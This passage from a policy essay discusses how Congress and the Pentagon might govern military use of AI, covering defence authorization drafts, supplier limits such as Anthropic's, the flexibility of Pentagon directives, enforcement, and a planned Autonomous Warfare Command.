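The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June. Kelly voted against it despite the provision on human responsibility, citing the bill's cost and the president's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act.

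The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a later text, dated 8 December 2026. It appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. It did not yet have a bill number, so it was not law. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomy in uncrewed ships and on autonomous defences against small drones, but none on human judgment over the use of force. The Senate committee's requirements could still appear under a later title, as the 2024 nuclear provision did in its act (section 1638). *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) mainly describes the bill's funding, which meets the president's main request for defence spending but omits a further $350 billion.

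### Should suppliers have a say?

Michael argued that the government, not technology companies, should have the final say over how the military uses AI. This is a good argument, though an incomplete one. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If five suppliers each set their own limits, a commander with a mixed fleet would have to remember which drones could do what. A company might also change its terms during a war. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

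A company can decline to sell a product for one purpose without taking command of an army. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said that the answer to such a disagreement was to cancel the contract, and that the campaign against Anthropic went much further, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Suppliers may also know things that the buyer doesn't. If an engine maker warned that its engine would fail above a certain temperature, an air force would be unwise to treat the warning as an attempt to control its missions. Amodei's claim about reliability is similar, although the Pentagon can check it by testing the model itself.

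The argument from democracy also supports a statute better than it supports an "any lawful use" clause. Where Congress has not set a rule on timing, the clause leaves the decision to the department, which can rewrite its policy without a vote. The officials who decide work for an elected president, so their decision has some democratic authority, but the public may not learn what it is.

Contracts are a poor place for the main rule, but they can be useful for setting limits specific to a product. For example, a supplier could state that it has tested its software on tanks in open country but not on vehicles in towns. That would help an officer judge how much to leave to the software.

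### Should the rule be easy to change?

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date six months after officials write it. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon directive, said his team had drafted it to adapt to new technology. A directive can also distinguish between a ship's gun and an autonomous tank in more detail than Congress is likely to, and officials can correct a mistake without waiting for a majority in both chambers.

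Flexibility also makes it easy to lose a safeguard without much debate. The 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous drones from choosing new targets after losing contact, and the 2023 text left that rule out. Officials may have had good reasons, but nobody had to defend the change in a vote. Annual reviews and a board that can waive requirements will create more opportunities for changes like that.

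Horowitz supports a role for Congress. He was not especially worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought legislation could enshrine "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force. Gillibrand similarly said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm" and that existing law was not keeping up with AI.

Congress can also act faster than supporters of flexibility suggest. It passes a defence act every year, as often as NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review the directive. It could set a minimum requirement in law, such as a time limit and a defined area for every autonomous search, and let the Pentagon set the specific limits for each weapon. Officials could then change a limit that proved wrong, but could not abolish limits altogether.

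Vague wording is harder to correct in a statute than in Pentagon policy. If Congress enacts "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it, it may strengthen the view that an order given before launch is enough. The Pentagon has interpreted the phrase flexibly for more than a decade, and American courts often presume that Congress accepts the established official interpretation of a phrase it adopts. A senator who wants to require live approval for strikes near civilians might therefore do better to write only that requirement into law, rather than the whole Pentagon directive.

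Even a precisely worded requirement would need someone to enforce it. American courts are reluctant to review decisions made in battle, and the family of someone killed abroad would probably struggle to sue, so Congress would have to enforce the requirement mostly through reports, hearings and its control of funding. The Senate committee's store of incident data would help if the Pentagon reported incidents honestly.

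*Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the week of the September deadline, argues for "hardcoding" human control into weapons instead of relying on definitions. A drone built to require a valid approval code cannot fire without one, even if its operator does not know the directive. But someone still has to decide which weapons need the code and how long an approval lasts, and whoever can update the software can remove the check.

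### The new command

Congress may get another chance to set conditions. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027.

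The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June, with responsibility for joint training and doctrine. If the new command gets that responsibility, its manuals may affect the timing of human decisions more than the directive does. A manual could specify whether a drone unit must renew an order every ten minutes or every six hours, which a general standard of appropriate judgment leaves open. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and does not mention human judgment.

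A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, which could insist on rules for human decisions in return. But the Pentagon has prepared for Congress not passing legislation. According to the internal memo of 30 November, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" in that case.
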